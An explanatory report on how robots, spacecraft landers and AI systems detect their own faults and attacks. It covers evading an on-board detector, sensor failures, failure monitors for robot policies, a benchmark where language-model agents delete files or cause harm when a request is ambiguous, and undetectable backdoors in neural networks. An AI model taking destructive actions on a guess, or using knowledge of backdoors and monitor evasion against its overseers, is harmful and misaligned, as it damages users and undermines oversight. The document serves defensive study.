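A 5% false-alarm rate would be a much bigger problem on a working vehicle than in this experiment, because about 95% of the experiment's packets were malicious, while almost all the packets on a working vehicle would be normal. If one packet in 10,000 were malicious, the detector would raise about 500 false alarms for every real one. The robot could reduce false alarms by waiting for many suspicious packets in a row before raising an alarm, but an attack that needs only one or two false commands would then get through.

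Kaasen and colleagues also trained detectors on normal traffic alone. The detectors predicted where each packet should go and flagged packets that took an unlikely path. Three versions reached 99% accuracy, but this figure does not separate missed attacks from false alarms. The researchers present both experiments as evidence that detection is feasible, but expect considerably weaker results with more realistic traffic.

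The vehicle was also easier to attack than it should have been because the manufacturer's restrictions prevented the researchers from switching on ROS 2's security features. These features can authenticate components, restrict which channels they use and encrypt their messages. The researchers designed the attacks to evade them as far as possible. They believe, but have not tested, that most of the attacks would still work with the features on, since a compromised component already has the keys and permissions it needs.

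Mobility Engineering Technology's *New Cyber Algorithm Shuts Down Malicious Robotic Attacks* describes work at the University of South Australia that uses a neural network to detect intercepted messages on a military ground robot. Signing messages would also help against an attacker who intercepts them, because that attacker does not have the keys, but it would not help against a compromised component that signs its own false commands.

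In both experiments, the hostile device or component was separate from the detector. An attacker who controlled the computer running an on-board detector could make it report normal behaviour whatever the data showed, as with any other self-test. This would be harder if the detector ran on a separate computer with its own connection to the sensors. If the sensor data still passed through the compromised computer, the attacker could falsify it before it reached the detector.

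Kaasen and colleagues expect choosing a response to be the hardest part. The vehicle might disable a sensor, ignore certain messages, abandon the mission or do nothing. An automatic response also gives an attacker another target. If the vehicle stops whenever its detector raises an alarm, an attacker who can cause false alarms can stop it without sending a false command to the brakes.

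## Can a robot tell its own fault from a change in the world?

Choosing a response is hard even without an attacker, because one unexpected reading can have several causes. Suppose the delivery robot holds its motor at a power that normally gives 1.5 metres a second on level ground, but the wheel sensor reads 1.2. The sensor may be reading low, the motor may be failing, or the robot may have started up a hill. Two more measurements can separate these explanations:

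| Cause | Wheel sensor | GPS speed | Tilt | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel sensor reads 20% low | 1.2 m/s | 1.5 m/s | Level | Use the GPS speed instead |
| Motor has lost 20% of its effectiveness | 1.2 m/s | 1.2 m/s | Level | Return to the depot |
| Hill | 1.2 m/s | 1.2 m/s | Uphill | Add power |

A wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong response. If the speed sensor reads too low and the robot responds as it would to a hill, the controller will add power until the sensor reads 1.5 metres a second, when the robot is actually travelling at 1.875. Adding power to a failing motor may overheat it. A robot that treats every hill as a failing motor will keep returning to the depot with its parcels undelivered.

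A test pulse can also distinguish a weak motor from a slope, but measuring the tilt does so without disturbing the robot's motion. Robots often measure tilt with an accelerometer, which responds both to gravity and to changes in speed, so the reading can be ambiguous. On a 3-degree slope, an accelerometer that points forwards reads about 0.51 metres per second squared, the same as on level ground when the robot is speeding up at that rate. The duration of the reading usually distinguishes the two cases, because a robot accelerating at that rate from rest would reach 1.5 metres a second in about three seconds. If the reading lasts longer and the speed is steady, the robot is on a slope.

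However, an accelerometer with a constant error of 0.51 would show a hill on every street, so a failing motor would look like a healthy one going uphill. As with the biased position sensors, the robot can identify the cause only by assuming that few things have gone wrong at once.

Some of the best-documented mistakes of this kind come from spacecraft landings, where the software has to choose an explanation within seconds and nobody can intervene.

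### Mars Polar Lander: a jolt mistaken for the ground

NASA never heard from its Mars Polar Lander again after it reached Mars on 3 December 1999. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, traces the probable cause to a false signal from the lander's legs.

Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software therefore shut them down as soon as any one leg sensor indicated contact on two consecutive readings, taken 10 milliseconds apart. The board's reconstruction runs as follows:

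1. At about 1,500 metres, while the lander was hanging from its parachute, the legs swung out into their landing position. The jolt briefly switched on at least one sensor.
2. The software received two "touchdown" readings in a row and stored a touchdown for that leg.
3. The jolt died away and the sensor correctly read "no touchdown" again, but the software did not clear the stored value.
4. About 63 seconds after the legs had deployed, the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres. The software now checked the leg sensors, because any sensor still indicating contact at this height had to be faulty. They all passed.
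5. With the check complete, the software could act on a touchdown. It used the value stored at 1,500 metres and shut down the engines.
6. The lander was descending at about 13 metres a second. It fell the remaining distance and hit the ground at 20 to 22 metres a second.

The stored value was a latent error for those 63 seconds. The sensor check could not reveal it because the sensor was working and only the software's record of its state was wrong. Engineers had tested the software with a sensor stuck "on", and it correctly ignored that sensor. JPL notes that this test gave the engineers some confidence in the design, but they never tested a signal that came and went.

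The jolt registered as a touchdown only if its signal lasted long enough to appear in two readings in a row. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds never could, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Between those limits, it depended on when the readings fell, so a 12-millisecond signal had a 20% chance and a 16-millisecond signal a 60% chance. Engineers later took a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, and deployed its legs twice in a chamber at Martian temperatures. The signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in one test and 16, 12 and 25 in the other. Each test produced a signal longer than 20 milliseconds, which would have caused the engines to shut down early.

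The project had several chances to find the problem. A system requirement prohibited any use of the touchdown data above 12 metres, a limit later changed to 40, but this restriction was left out of the software requirements, so nobody tested it. In June 1998, engineers deployed the legs with the touchdown software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly because of a mistake in a drawing. The engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the deployment. The fault was discovered only after the loss, when an engineer testing the 2001 lander pressed a touchdown button too early, released it and was surprised that the engines still shut down.

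No flight data confirm this account, because the project had saved money by not transmitting data during the descent. JPL lists six other plausible failures that it cannot rule out. The board still has little doubt about the probable cause, and the leg tests support it well, because most produced signals long enough to trigger the fault.

### Schiaparelli: a healthy radar and a negative altitude

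The European Space Agency (ESA) had much better evidence when its test lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016, because the lander transmitted data throughout most of its descent. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, summarises the findings of the inquiry board. The timeline below combines its times with two altitudes, 12 and 7.8 kilometres, from ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016):

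| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute deploys at 12 km |
| About a second later | The lander swings faster than its inertial unit can measure, and the software's estimate of its orientation goes wrong by about 165 degrees |
| 14:46:03 | The heat shield separates, at 7.8 km |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on and measures distances correctly |
| 14:46:46 | The radar and inertial data have disagreed for more than five seconds, and the software starts using the radar anyway |
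| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its parachute |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, at about 3.7 km |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres a second |

The inertial unit raised a flag when the rotation exceeded its range. While the flag was up, the software calculated as if the lander were turning steadily at the maximum rate, although it was really swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second. Engineers had expected the flag to last only 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees a second, which simulations before the flight had shown to be possible, the software would add only 2.25 degrees of rotation in that time, and would take more than a second to add 165 degrees. Tolker-Nielsen writes that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only as long as expected.

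The software then used the wrong orientation to convert the radar's distance into an altitude:

altitude = radar distance × cosine of the radar's angle from straight down

If the lander is upright, the angle is close to zero and the altitude almost equals the distance. With an estimated angle of 165 degrees, a distance of 4 kilometres gives an altitude of 4 × (−0.97), or about −3.9 kilometres. This altitude, far below ground, met the condition for releasing the parachute. It also met the condition for stopping the thrusters, which depended on an energy calculated from height and speed. The thrusters ran for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

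The software detected that the radar and the inertial data disagreed but failed to diagnose the cause, because its designers had planned only for a faulty radar and assumed that the estimated orientation was correct. Since the lander could not land without its radar, they had also programmed the software to use the radar after a few seconds even if the disagreement continued. The software therefore combined a correct distance with a wrong orientation.

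Neither instrument had broken. The inertial unit was some way from the lander's centre of mass, so any rotation also affected its accelerometers. The investigators calculated the rotation from the accelerometer data, and the result agreed well with the gyro readings. The rapid swinging was real, and the board concluded that engineers should have expected it from a parachute opening at about twice the speed of sound. The intrinsic part of the failure was how the software handled a reading beyond the sensor's range.

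### Hakuto-R Mission 1: a cliff mistaken for a sensor fault

Hakuto-R Mission 1, a Moon lander built by the Japanese company ispace, crashed after its software rejected correct altitude readings. The descent began about 100 kilometres above the surface at 00:40 Japan time on 26 April 2023, according to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023).

On its way to the landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, which Mehta's *Moon Monday #129* identifies as Atlas. The ground dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the measured altitude rose sharply. The gap between this measurement and the software's own estimate was larger than the designers had allowed for, so the software treated the altimeter as faulty and ignored it from then on. The designers had added this filter to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed.

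At about 01:43, the scheduled landing time, the lander was upright and had slowed to less than 1 metre a second, as planned. Its estimated altitude was zero, but its true altitude was about 5 kilometres. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell. On the Moon, a fall of 5 kilometres takes about 79 seconds and ends at about 127 metres a second.

The company had changed the landing site after its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. This explanation is convincing but incomplete, because the 3-kilometre cliff accounts for only part of the 5-kilometre error and ispace does not explain the rest. It also comes from the company's own analysis rather than an outside inquiry.

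### Why a stricter check is not enough

Mars Polar Lander's software mistook an internal disturbance for contact with the ground, and Hakuto-R's software mistook a real change in the terrain for an internal fault. A plausibility check rejects any reading too far from the expected value. As with a residual threshold, a stricter limit lets through fewer false readings but rejects more true ones.

Suppose a lander's software compares each altimeter reading with a predicted altitude. With a healthy altimeter, the difference has a standard deviation of 1 kilometre, because the terrain is uneven and the prediction is imperfect. With a faulty altimeter, the standard deviation is 4 kilometres. If both differences follow the bell curve, the choice of limit has these effects:

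| Largest difference accepted | Healthy readings rejected | Faulty readings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 32% | 20% |
| 2 km | 4.6% | 38% |
| 3 km | 0.3% | 55% |
| 4 km | 0.006% | 68% |

No limit in the table reduces both errors at once. The best choice depends on how often the altimeter fails and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose the altimeter has a 1% chance of being faulty, and its reading suddenly differs from the prediction by 3 kilometres. A faulty altimeter is about 17 times as likely as a healthy one to produce that difference, but before the reading, the altimeter was 99 times as likely to be healthy as faulty. The probability of a fault is therefore only about 15%, and the software should keep using the altimeter. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the best limit is about 3.6 kilometres. It should be higher if the lander has no other way to measure its altitude, because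 wrongly rejecting the altimeter would then be fatal.

Mars Polar Lander faced this danger too. JPL found a flaw in how the lander's software decided whether to accept radar data. If the radar's velocity wrongly appeared to disagree with a velocity calculated from the lander's state before it entered the atmosphere, the software could reject a working radar and try to land without it, which was extremely unlikely to succeed. The lander could also have crashed through the opposite error, accepting a false touchdown signal.

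Waiting for more readings can reduce false alarms without rejecting a sensor permanently, but it takes time. In JPL's tests, the signals from the leg jolt typically lasted up to 33 milliseconds. To ignore a signal that long, the software would have had to wait for five "touchdown" readings in a row instead of two. Confirming a real touchdown would then have taken 40 to 50 of the 50 milliseconds allowed for stopping the engines.

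### Checks that could have separated the explanations

Software can reduce both kinds of mistake by using evidence that differs depending on the cause. All three landers already had some such evidence on board.

Mars Polar Lander's altitude ruled out a touchdown at the moment it passed 40 metres. Descending at 13 metres a second, it was at least 2.3 seconds from the ground, even with its engines off. The engineers of the 2001 lander fixed the fault with one line of code that clears the stored touchdown signal before each new pair of readings. This removes the false signal without delaying the response to a real touchdown.

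JPL's wider recommendations are about finding such faults before launch:

- Document how every sensor that feeds a software decision behaves, including any brief false signals, and test the software with those signals.
- Have the engineer responsible for a sensor attend reviews of the software that uses it. The touchdown sensor's engineer had been absent.
- Repeat any important test that had a mistake in its setup.
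- Transmit data during the descent, so that investigators can learn from a failure.

For Schiaparelli, Tolker-Nielsen recommends checks based on simple physics. An altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value in one second. A lander's downward acceleration during the final descent cannot exceed gravity. The software estimated that the lander was almost upside down, but it could also have ruled this out because the radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would be impossible in that position.

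Even if a check had flagged the error, the software would have needed another way to land to save the lander. The board recommends backup modes and suggests that the radar could have supplied the lander's orientation relative to the vertical. It believes a safe landing might still have been possible after the inertial unit's error. Limits on money and time had discouraged such precautions. The project had switched from redundant electronics to a single set during development, and the board found that pressure to meet the launch date made shortcuts in fault handling more likely.

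For Hakuto-R, ispace planned to change the software and simulate the terrain more thoroughly. An accurate map of the route would have included the crater rim, so the jump in the altimeter reading there would not have seemed implausible. A less drastic filter could also have helped. After a real cliff, the readings jump and then keep changing in step with the lander's descent, so the software could have ignored them for a few seconds and accepted them again if they followed this pattern. This test would catch an altimeter that was stuck or giving random values, but not one that had suddenly developed a constant 3-kilometre error.

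Hakuto-R's slow descent was another clue that its altitude estimate was wrong. A lander at an altitude of zero should touch the ground almost immediately, so each further second without contact made the estimate less credible. By the time the lander could have recognised the error this way, however, it might not have had enough fuel left to descend 5 kilometres safely.

### Two recent crashes

In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones shut off their propellers more than 200 feet (about 60 metres) up during a test flight in Oregon (Unmanned Airspace, *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*). The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. According to DroneDJ (2025), a software change had made the drones' lidar more sensitive, and in rain it falsely indicated that they were on the ground. The error was the same as Mars Polar Lander's, but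 it required both an extrinsic cause, the rain, and an intrinsic one, the new software.

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, also had two metal switches underneath that the ground pushed in on landing. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) cites an unnamed person familiar with the design, who said that two of the three sensors had to agree before the drone registered a landing. The newer MK30, the model that crashed, did not have these switches. Slashdot reports that an Amazon spokesperson said the company had found other ways to replicate them.

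Under the MK27's rule, a false lidar reading could not have stopped the propellers unless at least one switch was also wrong. Contact sensors alone can also give false signals, as Mars Polar Lander's did, but rain that confuses a lidar is unlikely to press a metal switch.

The second crash also followed a problem with altitude measurements. ispace's next lander, Resilience, crashed on the Moon on 6 June 2025, and this time the sensor was at fault. ispace (2025) found that the laser rangefinder had started giving valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down enough. The lander sent its last data from 193 metres up, at a speed of 42 metres a second, according to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*. At that speed, it was less than five seconds from the ground.

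SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that the software changes ispace made after Mission 1 had worked. But software that makes better use of a rangefinder cannot help if the rangefinder provides no valid readings in time. During the descent, missing readings could have meant that the laser was weak, that it was pointing the wrong way or that the ground was still out of range. After 18 days with the recorded flight data, ispace's engineers had ruled out an installation error and an abnormal orientation, but they could not tell whether the rangefinder had deteriorated during the flight or had never performed as well as they expected. The company set up a review with outside experts.

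## Can learned components tell when they are wrong?

Investigators could trace most of the landers' mistakes to rules that engineers had written, such as the limit on how far an altitude reading could jump. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numbers, called weights, instead of written rules. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The delivery robot might use one network to recognise kerbs and another, called a policy, to choose its movements.

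A network can give a wrong answer even when no component has broken. The camera works, the processor calculates correctly and the software is the version the manufacturer approved, so heartbeats, memory tests and remote attestation all pass. The robot needs some sign that the answer itself is wrong, and an obvious candidate is the confidence that many networks report with each answer.

### Confidence and calibration

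A network that classifies images calculates a score for each possible answer. A standard formula, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of an answer = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the answers

Suppose the robot's network classifies each image as "clear pavement", "kerb" or "person", and one image produces scores of 4, 1 and 0. These scores convert to probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%, so the robot drives on.

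The probabilities always add up to 100%, so the network returns an answer for any input. If snow covers the street for the first time, the network still divides 100% among the same three answers, and its confidence can even rise. For example, if the snowy image produces scores of 8, 2 and 0, the probability of clear pavement is 99.7%. The formula measures how far the highest score is ahead of the others, not how closely the image resembles the training examples.

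A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Engineers can check this only on correctly labeled images, and the result applies only to similar images. A common correction divides every score by a constant. Dividing scores of 4, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the confidence in the top answer from 94% to 74%, but the answer is still "clear pavement".

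Good calibration is also not enough to detect individual errors. A network that is right on 80% of images and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong decisions and hidden triggers

A monitor can look for inputs that differ from the training examples, such as snow, by comparing the network's internal values with those recorded during training. The snow is an extrinsic threat, but the network's inability to handle it is an internal fault.

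A network can also be wrong about a familiar input, for example by classifying an ordinary grey kerb as a shadow. A monitor that detects unfamiliar images will miss this error.

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern that an attacker plants during training to make the network behave as the attacker wants. For example, a particular sticker on a lamp post might make the robot classify a road as pavement. Without the sticker, the network behaves normally and passes its tests. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) classifies backdoors as exogenous because an outside adversary starts the attack. After training, however, the backdoor is part of the network's weights, so detecting it means finding a compromise inside the system.

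### Monitors for robot policies

Much recent work on detecting wrong decisions concerns vision-language-action models. These networks take camera images and an instruction such as "place the carrot in the bowl", and output robot movements. *SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor, a smaller model that estimates how likely the task is to fail. It uses the network's internal features, which are the numbers the network calculates on the way to its output. The monitor learns from recordings of successful and failed runs, and the tests include tasks that were not in its training data.

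Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, identify a weakness in how that monitor learns. It labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot grasped the carrot correctly and dropped it only at the end. Their own monitor also needs only one label for each run, but it learns by comparing runs. For each pair of a failed and a successful run, training tries to reduce this penalty:

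penalty = the larger of 0 and (margin − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run)

If the margin is 1 and the highest score is 0.7 in the failed run and 0.4 in the successful one, the penalty is 0.7. Training reduces the penalty by raising the failed run's highest score or lowering the successful run's. Because the formula uses only the highest scores, the monitor does not have to score the successful grasp as a failure. A second penalty makes the average score in a failed run higher after its sharpest rise than before it.

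The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a limit that varies over the run. Park and colleagues set this limit from successful runs with a method called conformal prediction, which guarantees that the share of successful runs with a false alarm stays below a chosen value. They averaged their results over values of 15%, 20% and 25%. At 20%, an arm that completed one task a minute could have up to 12 false alarms an hour. The guarantee depends on new runs resembling the ones used to set the limit. For new tasks, they had to set the limit from familiar tasks, so the guarantee holds only approximately where the robot is most likely to need the monitor.

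The table gives balanced accuracy on new tasks, which is the average of the share of failed runs that raised an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. Guessing gives 50%.

| Policy and tasks | Setting | Policy's success rate | *SAFE*, better version | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, household tasks | Simulation | 51% | 78% | 83% |
| π0, household tasks | Simulation | 84% | 80% | 89% |
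| π0.5, varied handling tasks | Simulation | 40% | 64% | 71% |
| π0.5, cubes | Real arm | 61% | 80% | 91% |
| π0.5, kitchen objects | Real arm | 64% | 88% | 97% |

All these figures come from Park and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, although they tuned both the same way. The figures for the real arm are encouraging, but the cube and kitchen groups have only four tasks each. Each figure averages three random splits of those tasks, and each split tested the monitor on 40 runs of a single new task. Balanced accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed detections from false alarms. If the policy succeeded 84% of the time, and a monitor caught 89% of failures but also flagged 11% of successes, about four in ten alarms would be false.

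In the simulated household tasks, the new monitor raised its alarms slightly before the failure began, on average by 2% to 8% of the run's length. In a 30-second task, that would be roughly 0.6 to 2.3 seconds of warning. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, labelled the start of each failure from the full video, so small differences in timing depend partly on its labels. On OpenVLA's new tasks, the more accurate version of *SAFE* raised its alarms much later, on average 27% of the run's length after the failure began, or about 8 seconds in a 30-second task.

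Park and colleagues also tested whether OpenVLA's own confidence could predict failure, using four measures calculated from the probabilities the policy gave to its chosen actions. The measures had a balanced accuracy of 49% to 53%, no better than guessing. The researchers' monitor, which used internal features from the same policy, scored 83% to 85%. The features therefore contained information about failure that the confidence measures did not, but extracting it took a second model trained on past failures.

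Methods that look for unfamiliar internal features did worse on new tasks. With OpenVLA, one fell from 67% on familiar tasks to 51% on new ones. Like other anomaly detectors, these methods can mistake an unusual but successful run for a failure.

A separate vision-language model that watched the video scored 71% and took 2.3 seconds per step, compared with 84% and a thousandth of a second for the internal monitor. This is evidence that an outside view is not always better, although the outside model was fairly small and had not been trained for the task. The internal monitor can also help the robot avoid failures. When π0 generated several movements and the robot carried out the one with the lowest failure score, the success rate in simulation rose from 83.4% to 87.4%.

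### Faulty sensors under a policy nobody can inspect

A learned policy also depends on sensors that can break, and the company operating the robot may have no access to the policy's internal features. Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, designed a monitor for this case that receives only the policy's inputs and actions. They tested it on a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot. A constant gyro error of about 17 degrees a second kept the robot from walking properly in all 16 test runs.

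The monitor works in four steps:

1. Using fault-free runs, it fits a simple model that predicts the policy's commands to the joints. The model adds a regular walking rhythm to a set of corrections, each of which it can divide among the sensors.
2. It records how large each correction normally is at each point in the walking cycle.
3. During a run, it flags any correction more than two standard deviations from normal.
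4. It adds up how much each sensor contributed to the flagged corrections and selects the sensor with the highest total.

A repair step then replaces that sensor's reading with its normal value for that point in the cycle, or subtracts an estimated bias.

Ziegler and colleagues first tested diagnosis alone, using recorded runs and assuming that a fault was present. The monitor identified the right sensor for 27 of 37 faults. Another method, which measured only how unusual each sensor's readings were, identified 8. A more complex model predicted the policy's actions as accurately as the monitor did but identified only 5, so a model can imitate a healthy policy well and still be little use for diagnosis. A method with access to the policy's internals identified 33, but the difference between 27 and 33 could be due to chance.

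Detection during a run is harder, because the monitor also has to determine whether there is a fault. The monitor raised an alarm in 454 of 640 faulty runs (71%) and in none of 64 fault-free runs. Some of the other 186 faulty runs may have had faults too mild to matter, since the robot walked properly in 259 of the 640 without any repair. With detection and repair switched on, it walked properly in 382. When Ziegler and colleagues told the repair software which sensor was faulty, it walked properly in 451.

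There were no false alarms in the 64 fault-free runs, but Ziegler and colleagues calculate that the true rate could be as high as 5.7% per run. Each run lasted 20 seconds, so at that rate a robot walking continuously would have about ten false alarms an hour. The fault-free runs included pushes and sensor noise, which makes the result more convincing than 64 undisturbed walks would have been.

Every fault was present from the start of the run, but the median alarm came 5.48 seconds in. The monitor could not raise an alarm any earlier, and 444 of the 454 alarms came at that moment. The delay therefore reflects the monitor's design more than how hard the faults were to detect.

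All of these results come from simulation. The set of 37 faults does not reflect how often real sensors fail, and Ziegler and colleagues selected 10 of them after seeing how well an early version of the method handled those 10. The monitor identified 8 of those 10 and 19 of the other 27. On two other simulated robots, it identified 6 of 13 faults on one and 8 of 13 on the other.

### Comparing explanations for a bad image

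Learned components often process camera images, and a bad image can have several causes. In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) use counterfactual reasoning to compare these causes. They predict what the robot would measure in each case.

In one example, a simulated spacecraft navigates around an asteroid with a single camera. The software considers three faults: an unwanted rotation, a damaged lens, and a region where extreme lighting leaves few visible features even though the camera works. It uses six measures of the images and the spacecraft's motion, including the number of recognisable points, the sharpness and the change between frames. For each fault, the software simulates 30 scenarios to predict the values of these measures. It then compares the predictions with the actual values and updates the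 probability of each fault.

An active version also turns the spacecraft towards views where the three explanations predict different measurements. Choosing a view serves the same purpose as the test pulses that Noom and colleagues send to a motor. A penalty discourages turns that would take the spacecraft too far from its planned path.

With severe faults, every method, including a simple set of fixed limits, identified the cause within 0.4 seconds. With mild faults, only the active version succeeded. These results cover three scenarios at two severity levels, so they do not give a detection rate. Han and colleagues also assume that only one fault is present at a time, and the software can only select a cause from its list. If a broken lens and poor lighting occurred together, the list would contain no correct answer.

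### Unsafe decisions with no attacker

Language-model agents are AI systems that use tools such as email, files and databases to carry out tasks. They have no motors or bearings, but their own decisions can still cause harm. In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models as agents on isolated computers with working tools. Most of the 496 basic tasks involve an attack, but 55 have no attacker.

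In these 55 tasks, the user makes an ordinary request that leaves something important unclear. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete the old copies of a project when the folder does not show which copies are still in use. A safe agent would inspect the files without changing them, limit what it deletes or ask the user. An agent that guesses may destroy something nobody can recover. Other tasks involve private information buried in a long document, conflicting records or pressure to act quickly.

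A judge model scored each result from 0 (the harm happened) to 1 (the agent prevented it). Li and colleagues counted scores of 0.5 or less as unsafe:

| Model | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% |
| GLM-5 | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 36.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 49.1% |
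| Kimi-K2.5 | 50.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 60.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 61.8% |

Even the best model had an unsafe outcome in 11 of the 55 tasks. Li and colleagues chose tasks that make mistakes likely, so these figures do not estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. The ranking at the top is also uncertain, because only five tasks separate Claude Opus 4.6 from GLM-5. Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the results, including its own, because its judgements agreed best with people's in a small internal trial.

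Several of these models are no longer current. The percentages above may not apply to newer models from the same companies, which include Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

The experiment is good evidence that agents can cause harm without an attacker, but only indirect evidence about whether they can detect their own errors. Li and colleagues scored only the outcome of these tasks, so the scores don't show whether an agent that deleted the wrong files missed the ambiguity or mentioned the risk and went ahead anyway.

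### Can a language model find its own mistakes?

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) is a more direct test. It inserts the same error either into the user's text or into the model's own earlier text and keeps everything else identical. Tsui tested 14 openly available models that do not write out their reasoning before they answer. They often corrected the error in the user's text but missed it in their own. Tsui calls this difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it at 64.5%.

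This problem differs from the one in the PMC model, where a faulty unit cannot be trusted to test anything. The models in Tsui's experiment could find the error when it was presented as part of the user's text instead of their own. Inserted errors are artificial, but Tsui found a similar effect with errors the models had made themselves, some of which they caught only when the errors appeared in someone else's text.

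Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that contain few examples of a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. Further training on 5,306 such examples reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no further training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which would leave it at about 7%. The results may not carry over to models that reason at length before answering, because they often check their work along the way.

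Checking a piece of text still does not require any access to the network's internal state. Lindsey (2025), in Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could detect a change in that state. The test had three steps:

1. The researchers found the pattern of activations (the network's internal values) that corresponded to a concept, such as text in capital letters.
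2. They added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation.
3. They asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In successful trials, the model reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. The 20% rate applies only at the best network layer and injection strength the researchers found. The model did not detect weak injections, and strong ones made its answers incoherent.

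Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also obtained about 20%. Performance collapsed when they changed the form of the question, for example by asking the model to pick the concept from a list. The model was better at judging the strength of the injection, choosing the right one of four levels up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

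These experiments show that some language models can report certain changes in their own activations. A model that misses four out of five injections under the best conditions would be a poor fault detector. An injected concept is also very different from a wrong belief about a kerb, which may produce no unusual activations.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

The monitors for robot policies learn from past failures, but a backdoor causes no failures until its trigger appears. Engineers would therefore like to find backdoors before they put a network into service. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that this can be impossible in practice. They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test satisfies:

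| P(test flags the backdoored network) − P(test flags a clean network) | ≈ 0

The bars denote the size of the difference. An efficient test is one that a computer could finish in a reasonable time. Any such test that flags half of all backdoored networks would also flag about half of all clean ones, so it would barely help tell them apart.

The paper has two main results, which differ in what the tester can examine:

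- **Inputs and outputs only.** An attacker can give any network a backdoor such that no efficient test can find even one input on which the original and altered networks differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe.
- **The complete network and its training data.** For networks trained by one particular method, called random Fourier features, no efficient test can tell whether a backdoor is present even if the tester can examine every weight. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is too hard for any efficient algorithm. Cryptographers have good reason to believe this, because solving it would also solve well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

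The first result covers every network, but someone might still find the backdoor by examining the weights. The second rules this out only for one simple kind of network, with a similar result for another simple kind under a different assumption. Neither proves that the large networks in modern robots can hide a backdoor from a tester who has all the weights, but nobody has a general method for showing that a network has no backdoor.

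The obstacle also differs from the one Pasqualetti and colleagues described, which no amount of computing power can overcome. A backdoored network behaves differently when the trigger is present, but finding a trigger in advance could take longer than anyone could wait. The theorem does not rule out a monitor detecting the harm once someone uses the trigger. It also applies equally to the delivery robot's computer and an outside laboratory, so it does not show that self-detection is worse than detection by others.

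### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company does not always have to find a backdoor to make it harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use the network's answers to other inputs to correct its answer to a suspicious one. Suppose a network should multiply its input by 3, but a backdoor makes it return 100 when the input is 7. The user picks a random number r and calculates:

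answer for 7 = network's answer for (7 + r) − network's answer for r

If r is 12, the network returns 57 for 19 and 36 for 12, and the difference, 21, is the correct answer for 7. The network never receives 7, so the trigger has no effect. The user does not need to know that a backdoor exists or what activates it. If the network is wrong on only a few inputs, a random r will almost always avoid them, and repeating the calculation with several values of r makes an error even less likely.

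The method works only if the correct answers follow a known mathematical pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove guarantees for functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and for another class with a simple structure. Nobody knows of such a pattern for recognising kerbs in photographs, where adding or subtracting two street images does not add or subtract their labels.

Another defence adds random noise to the image several times and combines the network's answers. The noise can mask a trigger that is only a very small change to the image. A large, clear sticker would still be visible, and too much noise would also hide the kerbs.

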